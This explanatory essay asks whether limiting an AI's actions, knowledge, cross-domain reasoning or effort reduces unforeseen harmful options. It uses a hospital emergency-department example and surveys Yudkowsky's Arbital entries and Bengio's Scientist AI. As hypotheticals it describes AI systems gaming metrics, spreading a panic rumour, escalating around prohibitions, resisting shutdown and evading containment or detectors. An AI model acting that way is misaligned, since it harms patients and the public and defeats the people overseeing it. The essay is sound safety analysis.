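# Whether a narrower search gives an AI fewer unforeseen dangerous options

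## Background: how an AI's search can surprise its designers, and the proposal to narrow it

Many AI systems make decisions by search. They generate possible courses of action, score each one, and keep those that score well. Such a system can find one that its designers never thought of and would have forbidden if they had. One proposed remedy is to narrow the search by allowing the system fewer kinds of action, or having it reason about fewer subjects or combine fewer fields of knowledge in one plan, so that its designers would have less to foresee. The proposal comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it in several short pieces between 2015 and 2022.

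### Search, options and objectives

An option is anything the system could choose, whether a single action, such as calling in one more nurse, or a whole plan, such as a staffing policy for the winter. The option space is the set of options the system can find and consider. It excludes plans that would work but that the system cannot generate, and it may include plans that a person would never think of.

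The objective, written U, is the score by which the system ranks its options. A designer can change either the objective or the option space without changing the other. Suppose the objective is the square of a number and the options are the numbers from 0 to 3. The best option is 3, with a score of 9. If the options instead run from −10 to 3, the best option is −10, with a score of 100, even though the objective is the same.

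In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky measures the strength of a search by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the search. If the fraction is one in a million, the search has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, because 2 to the 20th power is roughly a million. He also says that the result of a strong search is easier to predict than the way it gets there. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can be fairly sure of losing and still have no idea which moves will beat them. This is harmless in chess, where the computer can only make legal moves, but few other tasks have such tight rules.

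The designers want the AI to achieve the intended value, written V, but the objective U captures only part of it. A fable in Arbital's *Context disaster* shows how an AI can raise U without raising V. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, now closed, with many entries on AI by Yudkowsky.) Some programmers want to make people happy, so they give an AI the objective of producing smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well, so U and V rise together. As it grows more capable, it learns that tickling people also works, and the programmers change the objective to rule that out. Later it works out that giving people heroin would score extremely well. Both times, the AI had gained more options while its objective stayed the same.

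### An AI in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to reduce waiting times in its emergency department. U is the average number of minutes between a patient's arrival and departure, whether to a ward, another hospital or home, and a lower average scores better. V is good care for sick people without needless delay.

The two overlap a good deal. Long waits can mean longer hospital stays, higher death rates and higher costs, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. In 2004 England gave its emergency departments a target of dealing with 98% of patients within four hours, and long waits fell significantly at first. According to a systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, targets of this kind can move people through the department faster, but this one did not consistently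 improve clinical outcomes.

Now picture three versions of the AI, all with the same objective.

Version A may only rearrange staff rotas. It can move nurses from quiet mornings to the Monday evening rush, stagger shift changes, or put a senior doctor at the front desk to sort the arrivals. An experienced head nurse could spot most of the problems in a proposed rota by reading it. But a harmful rota might still do very well on the average by concentrating staff on the many quick cases and leaving the few slow, serious ones short of staff.

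Version B may change anything inside the hospital. It can send ward patients home earlier in the day to free beds for people waiting downstairs. It can also cancel planned operations and use those beds, which helps one group of patients at the expense of another. Or it can move the people who have waited longest into a corridor, rename the corridor an assessment unit, and stop counting their waiting time. Hospitals have gamed such targets without AI. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines how gaming of a six-hour target varied between four health organisations and over time, and describes the gaming of similar targets in England as well documented.

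Version C lets the AI use any means. It might fund evening and weekend clinics with family doctors so that fewer people need the emergency department, or redirect ambulances to the next town. It might also spread a rumour of a deadly infection on the wards, which would empty the waiting room within a day. Spreading the rumour draws on knowledge of what frightens people and how news travels, which has nothing to do with running a hospital.

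From A to C, each version keeps all the options of the one before and adds more, so the best achievable average can only improve or stay the same, while V may get worse. But the wider versions add remedies as well as abuses, including some of the most important remedies. Researchers sort the ways of relieving a crowded emergency department into input solutions (fewer people arriving), throughput solutions (better use of staff and space inside) and output solutions (a quicker path to a ward bed). According to *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, a shortage of ward beds is the principal cause of the blockages that keep patients waiting. Version A can use only some of the throughput solutions, so it cannot free any ward beds.

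### What the designers foresee and what the system can find

Before switching on version C, its designers would ask what it might do. They would think of the evening clinics, and perhaps the ambulances, and judge the system by these foreseen options. But the system picks from its option space, which need not match the options they foresaw.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this mistake happens. Of the options that come to mind, a programmer finds the one with the highest U. That option is also good by the standard of V, so the programmer concludes that an AI maximizing U is a good idea. But the AI searches a set that contains both that option and one with a higher U that the programmer never considered. This can happen even if the programmer correctly judged every option that came to mind.

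The likely length of such a list depends on the field of work. *Rich domain*, another entry from the same body of writing, defines a rich domain as one where the strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search out all the best ones, and where the known rules give no easy way to prove that a particular event cannot happen. Its examples range from tic-tac-toe as pure logic, through chess and go, to the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole. Tic-tac-toe in the real world ranks as richer than go in the abstract because a player in a room can do things other than mark squares.

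The hospital example shows why the second part of the definition is worth having. With 40 nurses each assigned to one of three shifts, a single day has 3<sup>40</sup> possible rotas, about 12 billion billion, which is far too many for a manager to read. The manager can still say with some confidence what a rota will not do, such as start a rumour or reroute an ambulance. Version A therefore has an enormous option space with known limits, while nobody can say what the limits are for version C.

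Those limits hold only if a rota is all the system can produce. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, unless the player is a computer that can make its transistors work as a radio, get onto the Internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but every game and every computer is part of the real world, so a designer who calls an option space narrow is making a claim about the machinery and its surroundings as well as the rules.

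The same entry adds that a system can surprise its designers without being smarter than they are. It may be worse at the task overall but search a part of the option space that people handle badly, as in most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things. The entry also says that showing people the plan beforehand is not always enough, because they may not understand why it would work. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains it.

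### Where the proposal comes from

Designers who cannot foresee all the options in an AI's search can try to narrow the search until they can. Narrowing a search means limiting the actions, knowledge, combinations of subjects or effort that go into it, without changing its objective. Replacing version C with version A narrows the search by limiting the actions.

Yudkowsky's case for narrowing the search belongs to a larger programme, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to work in most of the fields that people can. A task-directed AGI would carry out a series of human orders, each of limited scope, rather than pursue long-term goals in the world on its own authority. Limited orders might need only limited powers. The claim for the plan is only that it might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".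 Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the approach as "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that the search returns the right answer. In the hospital example, the AI would never look for ways to influence the public, rather than looking for them and relying on the score to reject the bad ones.

Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle*, a short entry last edited in October 2017, comes closest to the subject. He expects whoever builds the first AGI to work in extremely dangerous conditions, where a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous. He concludes that the builders should choose the least dangerous plan that does the job, meaning the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer physical steps that look risky. By the same rule, if a dangerous class of thought is occasionally necessary, the AI should do as little of it as possible.

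His example is a search for ways to reach a goal "using strategies from across every possible domain". If such searches are dangerous, he writes, most routine searches might stay within one domain. Searches across all domains would be rarer and visible to the programmers. Each would need positive permission beforehand, and operators would check the results before the AI went any further. He calls cross-domain search necessary, so he proposes to limit and supervise it rather than abolish it. He does not argue in this two-sentence passage that such searches are in fact dangerous, only describes what could be done if they are.

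The idea got its name five years later, in a work of fiction. Yudkowsky was co-writing an online novel about a visitor from an invented world, dath ilan, whose planners have worked out in advance how they would build a limited AI if an emergency forced them to. One chapter lists their principles, including "domaining". Under this principle, the AI should learn only what it needs to understand its task, try to think about separate fields separately, and conduct most of its searches inside one field. The explanation given is that "cross-domain reasoning is where a lot of the threats come from." The only example is that an AI designing a tool for handling molecules should not reason about its human operators while it does so. The story doesn't say why, but a search that drew on both subjects could settle on a design that succeeds by misleading the people who inspect it.

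The list from the novel is good evidence of what Yudkowsky thinks a cautious builder would do, but very little evidence that this would work. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he said he was writing the list in one afternoon and had already treated some of its items, but not others, more seriously elsewhere. (Corrigibility is, roughly, the quality in an AI that lets its makers correct it or shut it down.) For domaining, the obvious earlier serious treatment is the two sentences from 2017.

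He had invited readers to write better lists. In a reply to that post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that such lists were useful for building this kind of system or for thinking about one. He asked what feature of a system's production or operation would make it corrigible. Another reader wrote a list whose first major principle was "locality", which meant that the AI should avoid affecting, optimizing or even reasoning about anything outside a small patch of space and time. This principle resembles domaining, and the reader noted that a system cannot avoid accidental effects outside its patch unless it reasons about what lies outside. The same reader expected that an AI obeying the whole list would probably do nothing directly useful, at least at first.

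The proposal therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether narrowing the search leaves designers with less to foresee, since there are billions of billions of possible rotas alone and a capable system may find a way around the restrictions. The second is whether having less to foresee reduces the risk. One of the remaining options may be harmful, or the hospital, still short of beds, may give the job to an AI with a wider search.

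## What exactly is made narrower: actions, knowledge, combinations of subjects, or effort

Whether a narrower search leaves designers with less to foresee depends on what they limit: the system's actions, its knowledge, the subjects it may combine, or its effort, including how far ahead it plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three of these as separate ways to make an AI less dangerous. Designers can restrict its knowledge to one field, reduce the scope of its actions, or let it plan only a short way ahead. Yudkowsky adds the limit on combining subjects.

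### The four limits in the hospital

Version A of the hospital AI, which is confined to staff rotas, is already limited in the actions it can take. Researchers often call the actions open to a system its affordances. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

A limit on knowledge restricts the facts a system holds and the models it uses to predict what will happen. The hospital could give its AI arrival times, bed counts, staff hours and a model of how queues form, and leave out newspapers, psychology and ambulance routes. Such an AI might be as free as version C to email anyone and still be unable to start a rumour of infection, because nothing in its facts or models would show that infections frighten people.

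This works only if the AI cannot deduce the missing facts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) considers the objection that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could gain new knowledge by reasoning from what it already had, without new experiments. The hospital's AI might not need to be that capable. It could deduce from ten years of arrival times that attendance collapsed during an outbreak. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing formal arguments that a system is safe, takes a developer's claim that a system is "knowledge-limited" to mean that it can neither retrieve nor deduce anything outside its approved knowledge.

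Domaining leaves the AI's knowledge in place but limits which parts of it a single search may use. Suppose the hospital also has its AI write public notices, such as a leaflet telling parents when a fever needs a doctor, so the AI has to know something about what worries people. Under domaining, it would use that knowledge when writing leaflets but not when looking for ways to shorten the queue. The rumour needs both fields, because it uses knowledge of what frightens people to shorten the queue. A good publicity campaign for the evening clinics needs both too, so under the permission rule that Yudkowsky suggested in 2017, the AI would have to ask before searching for one.

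A limit on effort restricts how many options the system examines, how good an option must be for it to stop searching, or how far ahead it looks. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a reader's repost of a list of principles from Yudkowsky's novel, has several such rules. The AI should think of ten members of a category and never try to list them all. It should stop looking for a strategy once it finds one or five minutes have passed. It should accept an adequate solution instead of looking for the best. Where possible, it should also work on subtasks with short-lived effects, with a separate copy of the AI for each stage.

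The hospital AI might examine a thousand rotas out of the 12 billion billion, stop at the first one that brings the average below three hours, and plan one week at a time. Examining only a thousand doesn't rule out any particular rota, since any of them could be in that thousand. A one-week horizon does rule out some options, but not always the dangerous ones. It would exclude evening clinics, which take months to set up, but not the rumour, which would work within a day.

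### Few actions, wide knowledge

Designers can set these limits independently of one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence. Its examples include a protein-folding system, which is highly intelligent in one field but has neither autonomy nor generality, and a robotic lawn mower, which has plenty of autonomy but little generality or intelligence.

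Limiting an AI's actions is less reassuring when its knowledge is wide. Suppose version A is still only allowed to change rotas, but it has read every personnel file and patient complaint. It finds that when one brusque doctor sorts the arrivals, many people give up and go home. The objective counts going home as a departure, so putting this doctor at the front desk every evening lowers the average. Some of those who leave are seriously ill, but the head nurse who checks the rota sees nothing odd about it.

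The designers had limited the AI to actions they thought they understood, but the effect of an action depends partly on what the AI knows when it picks the time and place. A limit on knowledge would help if the hospital kept the complaints from the AI and the AI could not spot the pattern in the departure times. Domaining would help if the designers treated patients' feelings as a separate field from staffing. A limit on effort would only make the AI less likely to find this rota.

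### Whitelists and blacklists

Each of these limits needs a rule for cases nobody foresaw. A whitelist allows only what the designers have approved, while a blacklist allows everything they haven't forbidden. If the hospital blacklists renaming corridors and cancelling operations, the AI may still spread a rumour, because nobody thought to forbid it. If the hospital whitelists only rotas, spreading a rumour is ruled out even if nobody thought of it.

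The list in Yudkowsky's novel specifies whitelists wherever the system draws a boundary, because a blacklist covers only the dangers people foresaw, and narrowing is supposed to help with the ones they didn't. Many practical techniques are still blacklists. For example, machine unlearning, which the *Singapore Consensus* recommends as a way to limit generality, suppresses a model's abilities in specific high-risk fields and leaves the rest alone.

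A whitelist can also let in more than its authors realise. "Any rota" sounds like a modest permission, and it covers the brusque doctor.

### Narrow goals and locked rooms

Giving the system a smaller goal is different from narrowing its search. The hospital could replace its open-ended objective with a modest one, such as bringing tonight's average below three hours. An AI with a finite task has less reason to keep going once it has finished, but the smaller goal leaves the means open, and a rumour would still meet tonight's target. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the example of an AI that fetches coffee. If the AI searches in general for ways to get the coffee, and is clever enough, it will by default also search for ways to avoid being shut down, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

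Physical confinement, which is also mistaken for narrowing, limits what an AI's plans can achieve, but the AI may go on generating the same plans. Suppose the hospital runs version C on a computer with no email, telephone or internet connection. Most of the AI's plans for reaching the public would now fail, but it could still be looking for one that works, perhaps through a night porter who repeats what it tells him.

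A limit on actions can therefore mean two different things. One version of the rota AI might contain a program that produces rotas and can't represent anything else. Another might contain a general planner, with a filter that throws away every output that isn't a rota. Both would send the head nurse a rota each Friday. But the general planner may be considering the whole hospital and the town around it, and looking for a rota that serves some other goal.

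### Directing, limiting and opposing

Yudkowsky names these differences in Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, which distinguishes three ways to get good behaviour from an advanced AI. Directing means that the AI wants the right thing in the field where it is working. Limiting means that it does not think or act in fields where nobody has made sure it wants the right thing. Opposing means that people assume the AI would do the wrong thing if it could, and try to stop it from succeeding.

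In the example, an AI suddenly receives an internet feed. A well-directed AI uses the internet to do good, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI does nothing with the feed, because its programmers have not whitelisted the internet as a subject to think about. Programmers who rely on opposing the AI have already cut the computer off from the internet and put it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI tries to imitate a mobile phone's signal by switching its memory on and off in the right pattern.

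Narrowing here means limiting, or "don't run the search", whereas opposing lets the search run and relies on it returning nothing. Arbital explains that opposing is a poor main plan because the designers would have to block every class of strategy the search might consider, including ones they had never imagined, and even if they succeeded they could hardly be confident of it. The phone-signal trick is no longer a surprise once someone has written it down, so listing such tricks gives little reassurance about the ones no one has thought of.

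Opposition still has a place as a fallback. Nuclear power stations have concrete shells in case the core melts, but their operators still try to prevent meltdowns.

The advice not to run the search is hard to act on because, as the coffee example shows, a search that the designers want tends to start smaller, unwanted searches. Arbital calls preventing this a major open problem.

### The omnipotence test

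The same body of writing contains a test that many narrow systems would fail. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be a disaster, then only ignorance or weakness was holding the AI in check, and the designers should treat that as a bug. It compares this to a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the program even if no such line-up was due for a hundred years, because the crash would be a sign that the program handled some general case badly.

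An AI has clearly failed if it leaves the public alone because it doesn't know that infections frighten people. Once it learns this, it has a reason to spread the rumour and no reason not to.

The same entry replies that a narrow system can be safe without depending on ignorance. If its designers whitelist plans, new options make no difference until the designers approve some of them. The entry recommends the same approach to sudden gains in ability. Programmers who plan to press a pause button when they see a jump in power are assuming they will have time. It would be better for the AI to suspend itself whenever it acquired an ability that nobody had vetted. To do this, it would only have to notice that something strange had happened, not know how to use unlimited power safely.

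How far this reply helps depends on the kind of narrowing. A whitelist of actions protects well against sudden power but less well against sudden knowledge. If version A gains control of the ambulances, it does nothing with them, because its whitelist allows only rotas. But an all-knowing version A could foresee what every rota would lead to, including which patient gives up and which nurse resigns, and could exploit this without leaving its whitelist. The designers could tighten the list by approving only rotas that closely resemble ones the hospital has already used safely, in line with the entry's proposal that planners generalize conservatively from approved plans. Even then, a rota that puts the brusque doctor on evening duty might look normal enough to be approved.

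Whether a limit on knowledge passes the test depends on how the designers kept the knowledge out. If they left it out of the training data or removed it by unlearning, the system has no rule to follow when the knowledge returns, and it fails. If the AI instead follows a whitelist of subjects it may think about, it would leave a newspaper unread if someone handed it one. But to recognise that the newspaper is off the list, it already needs a rough idea of what newspapers are about. Forbidden subjects could also come in through ordinary learning. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is not supposed to think about its own off switch. The best explanation of the world it observes includes an off switch, so a general search for good explanations may well produce the idea of one.

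The reply works fairly directly for domaining, since Yudkowsky's version already makes the AI stop for permission before it searches across fields. A new body of knowledge would belong to no approved field, so the AI would need permission before using it. But something has to sort incoming facts into fields, and some facts fit more than one. A collapse in attendance during an outbreak, for example, belongs to the study of queues as much as to the study of fear.

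Limits on effort give the least protection against unforeseen dangerous options. How much a five-minute limit restricts an AI depends on how fast it thinks. An AI that became a million times faster could do nine and a half years of its earlier work in five minutes without breaking the limit. A time budget doesn't list the permitted options, so it wouldn't make the AI pause when new ones appeared. The designers would need a separate alarm for sudden gains in ability. The rule of accepting the first adequate option works better because it doesn't depend on speed, but it doesn't ensure that the option is harmless.

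All these defences rely on some part of the system detecting that things have changed. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry doubted that designers should have to plan for one subsystem becoming omniscient while the others did not. The reader thought such safety would be nice to have but ambitious to ask for, and that large gaps in power were unlikely to develop unnoticed. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. This seems right, but it makes the detector the weak point, because a planner that had far outgrown it might produce a plan that the detector classified as an ordinary rota.

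An AI's ignorance can still be useful as a safeguard. According to the entry, estimates of what an AI cannot know or do are an acceptable basis for fallback measures, but a design should not rely on them alone.

### Scientist AI: wide understanding without goals

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI, would rather take away an AI's goals than its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe agency as resting on three pillars: affordances (the actions available to the AI), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence, which includes knowledge. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. They restrict both affordances and goal-directedness in case one restriction fails. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson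 and colleagues (2026) describe a system with few affordances and, as far as possible, no goals, whose understanding may be "of arbitrary depth and scope".

The design has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and an estimator, which assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks whatever the generator produces. Before training, the developers rewrite the data so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person said so at a certain time. The estimator can then learn from people's claims without treating them as true or acquiring the aims behind them.

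The other main safeguard is a training rule that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Training never rewards the estimator for the effects its answers have on the world. For example, if a hospital publishes a predicted wait of nine hours, some people will stay at home and the wait will fall. A system rewarded for short waits could learn to publish frightening forecasts. Under LawZero's rule, the forecast's effect on the queue never enters the training signal, so training doesn't teach the system to do this.

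A Scientist AI in the hospital could know all about epidemics, fear and the press. A manager might ask how long patients would wait if the wards sent people home by eleven in the morning, and how likely this was to harm someone, and the system would answer with probabilities. If the manager asked about a rumour, the system could predict that it would empty the waiting room without having any objective that made spreading it attractive. This answers the omnipotence test better than keeping the system ignorant could. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that an intelligent system without goals has no reason to use even vast affordances in any particular direction.

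In July 2026 the group published a mathematical case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They argue that such predictors are rare among those the training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. They specify what rewriting the data has to achieve but do not supply a finished method for it. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges, the result covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor as a component.

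An unforeseen option could return in those larger agents. Suppose the manager writes a short program that generates a million plans, asks the Scientist AI for the expected wait under each, and carries out the best. The program restores the original objective and can now draw on the Scientist AI's extensive knowledge. Bengio and colleagues foresee this kind of use and propose a guardrail, in which a copy of the Scientist AI estimates the chance that an answer or action will do harm and blocks it if that chance exceeds a set threshold. An online critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, thinks a single question could be enough to cause trouble, because a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it.

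The same critic argues that nobody can fully work out causes and effects without experiments, so an AI that only observes will fall behind those that act. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so fast. He also reports that Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

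Bengio and Yudkowsky differ less over safety checks than their proposals suggest. The list in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* allows wider thinking in the parts of an AI that ask yes-or-no safety questions than in the parts that devise solutions. A component that plans one day ahead should not consider the coming year, but a separate component may check whether the plan has effects that last a year, provided that its answers only raise warnings and don't shape the plan. LawZero's guardrail has a similar job. On either view, the hospital would want the system that checks the rotas to have information about the brusque doctor, even if it withheld that information from the system that writes them.

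*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, from Bengio's group, also describes a use for narrow knowledge. A broad Scientist AI could generate training data for a narrow AI that is superhuman in one field but has no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. The narrow AI could not escape human control by itself, though several with complementary skills might do so by working together.

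## Three ways a wide search goes wrong: unforeseen maxima, extreme solutions and near substitutes

All these limits aim to stop a search from settling on a harmful option that nobody foresaw. Whether a limit works depends on why the search would settle there, and Yudkowsky's writings describe three mechanisms. The AI may find a better-scoring option that its designers never considered. The best-scoring option may be an extreme case of what they asked for. Or, when they forbid a bad option, the AI may move to a very similar one.

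### Unforeseen maxima

Let N be the set of options that the designers considered when they judged the AI safe, and M the set that the AI searches. Write E[U | x] for the expected score of option x, and E[V | x] for its expected worth to the designers, where 0 is the worth of never switching the AI on. The unforeseen maximum, which an earlier section described in words, then has four parts in Arbital's account:

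- Option x has the highest E[U] of anything in N, so the designers expect the AI to choose it.
- E[V | x] is above 0, so they are glad for the AI to choose it.
- M contains x, but it also contains an option y that is not in N, and E[U | y] > E[U | x].
- E[V | y] is much lower than E[V | x], and may be below 0.

The width of the search matters in the third part. If every option in M were also in N, there could be no such y, and the designers could go wrong only by misjudging an option they had looked at. Narrowing is an attempt to shrink M until it fits inside N. But a small M doesn't help if it consists of options that people rarely think of. Yudkowsky made this point in a talk at Stanford, transcribed in *AI Alignment* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said the trouble is that the AI searches a larger space than people can, "or even just a different policy space".

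His example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a talk about compression. Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits, which requires finding a pattern in it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short formula that replaces many records of falling apples. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that an AI could receive a reward whenever it learned to store its past observations more compactly, in proportion to the number of bits saved. He argues that this reward would lead the AI to do science and make art, since both reveal patterns the observer had not noticed.

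He had considered how this could go wrong. An AI that sat in the dark would see perfectly predictable data, and one that stared at a screen of white noise would see data that can't be compressed. Neither would make progress, so neither would earn a reward.

Yudkowsky, speaking from the audience, suggested another option. The AI could build a device that encrypts a long stream of 1s so that it looks random, then later reveals the key. With the key, the AI could compress an enormous record to almost nothing and collect a huge reward. The device in effect produces the white noise followed by the dark room. Either one alone earns no reward, but moving from the first to the second scores far better than physics does.

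*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks 2010) gives a more exact version, due to Steve Rayhawk. A random-number generator turns a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2<sup>n</sup> bits. With a 40-bit seed, the sequence has about a trillion bits. Once the AI learns the seed, it can replace the whole sequence with those 40 bits and a short program, and a longer seed would save even more. The loophole disappears if the AI counts only the length of its programs, not their running time. It could then store a short program that tries every possible seed, so learning the right one would save nothing. But Schmidhuber meant his principle for machines with limited computing power, which could not run such a search.

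Looks proposes rewarding the compression of some data, such as books and pictures of faces, and giving no reward for compressing pseudorandom sequences. That would change U. Narrowing would leave U alone and prevent the AI from making the device. This is harder than it sounds, because the device could be an ordinary program that picks a number and hides it for a while.

The claim that compression would be the best and most moral goal for an AI comes from Arbital's account of Schmidhuber's talk. His own paper presents curiosity as an aid to an AI that also has other goals, and in it he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

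It is still striking that an expert who had looked for bad options missed this one. Arbital suggests this happens because people asked for ways to reach a goal think of normal ones that they would like. If so, N is a biased sample that leaves out the options with high U and low V, which the designers most need to see. A longer list compiled in the same way would have the same gap.

### Extreme solutions

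The harmful option is often an extreme one. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the option space and looks like a very strange example of what they wanted, or no example at all. An AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make each face as small as possible to fit in more of them.

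Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, makes the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes something that has n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

This happens because the variables compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes, the objective mentions only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective has fallen to its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources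 on an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective U includes only revenue and engagement. The table below uses made-up starting values that fit these rules, with zero as the lowest level for each attribute.

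| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

U rises throughout, while V rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Designers who checked partway, when V was highest, would have found the service working as well as it could.

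Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which V can fall without limit, and these require that the system be able to push a neglected attribute low enough. Narrowing the search should help here, because it protects whatever the remaining options don't affect. An AI that can change only staff rotas can leave a ward badly short of nurses, but it cannot close the ward or destroy the town's trust in the hospital. The paper recommends other remedies, such as discouraging large effects on the world or letting people revise the objective as the results come in.

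#### The cauldron, and why a pass-or-fail goal is not enough

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. An AI might do the same if its objective rewarded more water, since 4,000 buckets would score higher than four. The obvious correction is a pass-or-fail goal that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't.

In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky says that this goal might do little harm if the robot had only two options, a full cauldron and an empty one. The goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, including whether anyone drowns, but the robot would still pick the right one of those two outcomes. A robot with more options can reach outcomes where the omissions matter.

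The robot also has a reason to look for extreme solutions. Nothing is certain, so it maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. Four buckets might give it a 99.9% chance of success. Building more robots to keep pouring, in case it breaks down or somebody removes some water, might raise that to 99.99%, which increases its expected score. Some doubt always remains, so the robot always has a reason to do more. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* concludes that maximizing the probability of success turns a modest goal into an open-ended one.

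Suppose the designers tell the robot to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The four-bucket plan now passes, but so does flooding the workshop, and the robot takes whichever comes up first. Yudkowsky imagines that the part of the robot that suggests plans favors those that take up less disk space. If "keep pouring" takes up less space than "count to four and stop", the workshop floods even though the final test is easy to pass. A single maximizing step anywhere in the process can cause this failure, which is a problem for the rule in Yudkowsky's later novel that an AI should stop at the first adequate plan.

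### Near substitutes

The designers might notice the extreme plan and forbid it. In the cauldron example, they tell the robot to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The robot then uses its 50 kilograms to build other robots, which build more robots and flood the workshop.

When designers forbid the best-scoring option, the next best is often the most similar one that their rule doesn't cover, because whatever made the first score well probably applies to similar options too. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this pattern its name.

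The entry illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After the programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The example optimistically assumes that the programmers discover each bad plan in time and can still edit the objective.

| The programmers penalize | The AI then plans |
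|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | To give them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the official list | To invent a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | To build a separate machine that gives them heroin |
| Machines forcing heroin on people | To pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | To run advertisements for heroin |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | To help landladies with the garbage again |

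All seems well as the AI keeps improving, but once nobody can edit it against its will, it finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

In symbols, a bad option X<sub>1</sub> scores highest under the objective U<sub>1</sub>, so the programmers add a penalty P<sub>1</sub>. Under the new objective, U<sub>2</sub>, something acceptable scores highest until the option space grows to include X<sub>2</sub>, which differs from X<sub>1</sub> just enough to escape the penalty. Some substitutions in the story happen without any such growth. When the programmers penalize the heroin machine, the AI moves straight to paying humans, which it could presumably have done already. Freezing the option space would therefore not end the sequence if the space was already large.

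Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem:

- The AI is searching for whatever meets some criterion, so if one option is blocked it may come across another that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is rich, so people cannot be sure that they have described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden option.
- The AI has no exact definition of what people value in that domain.

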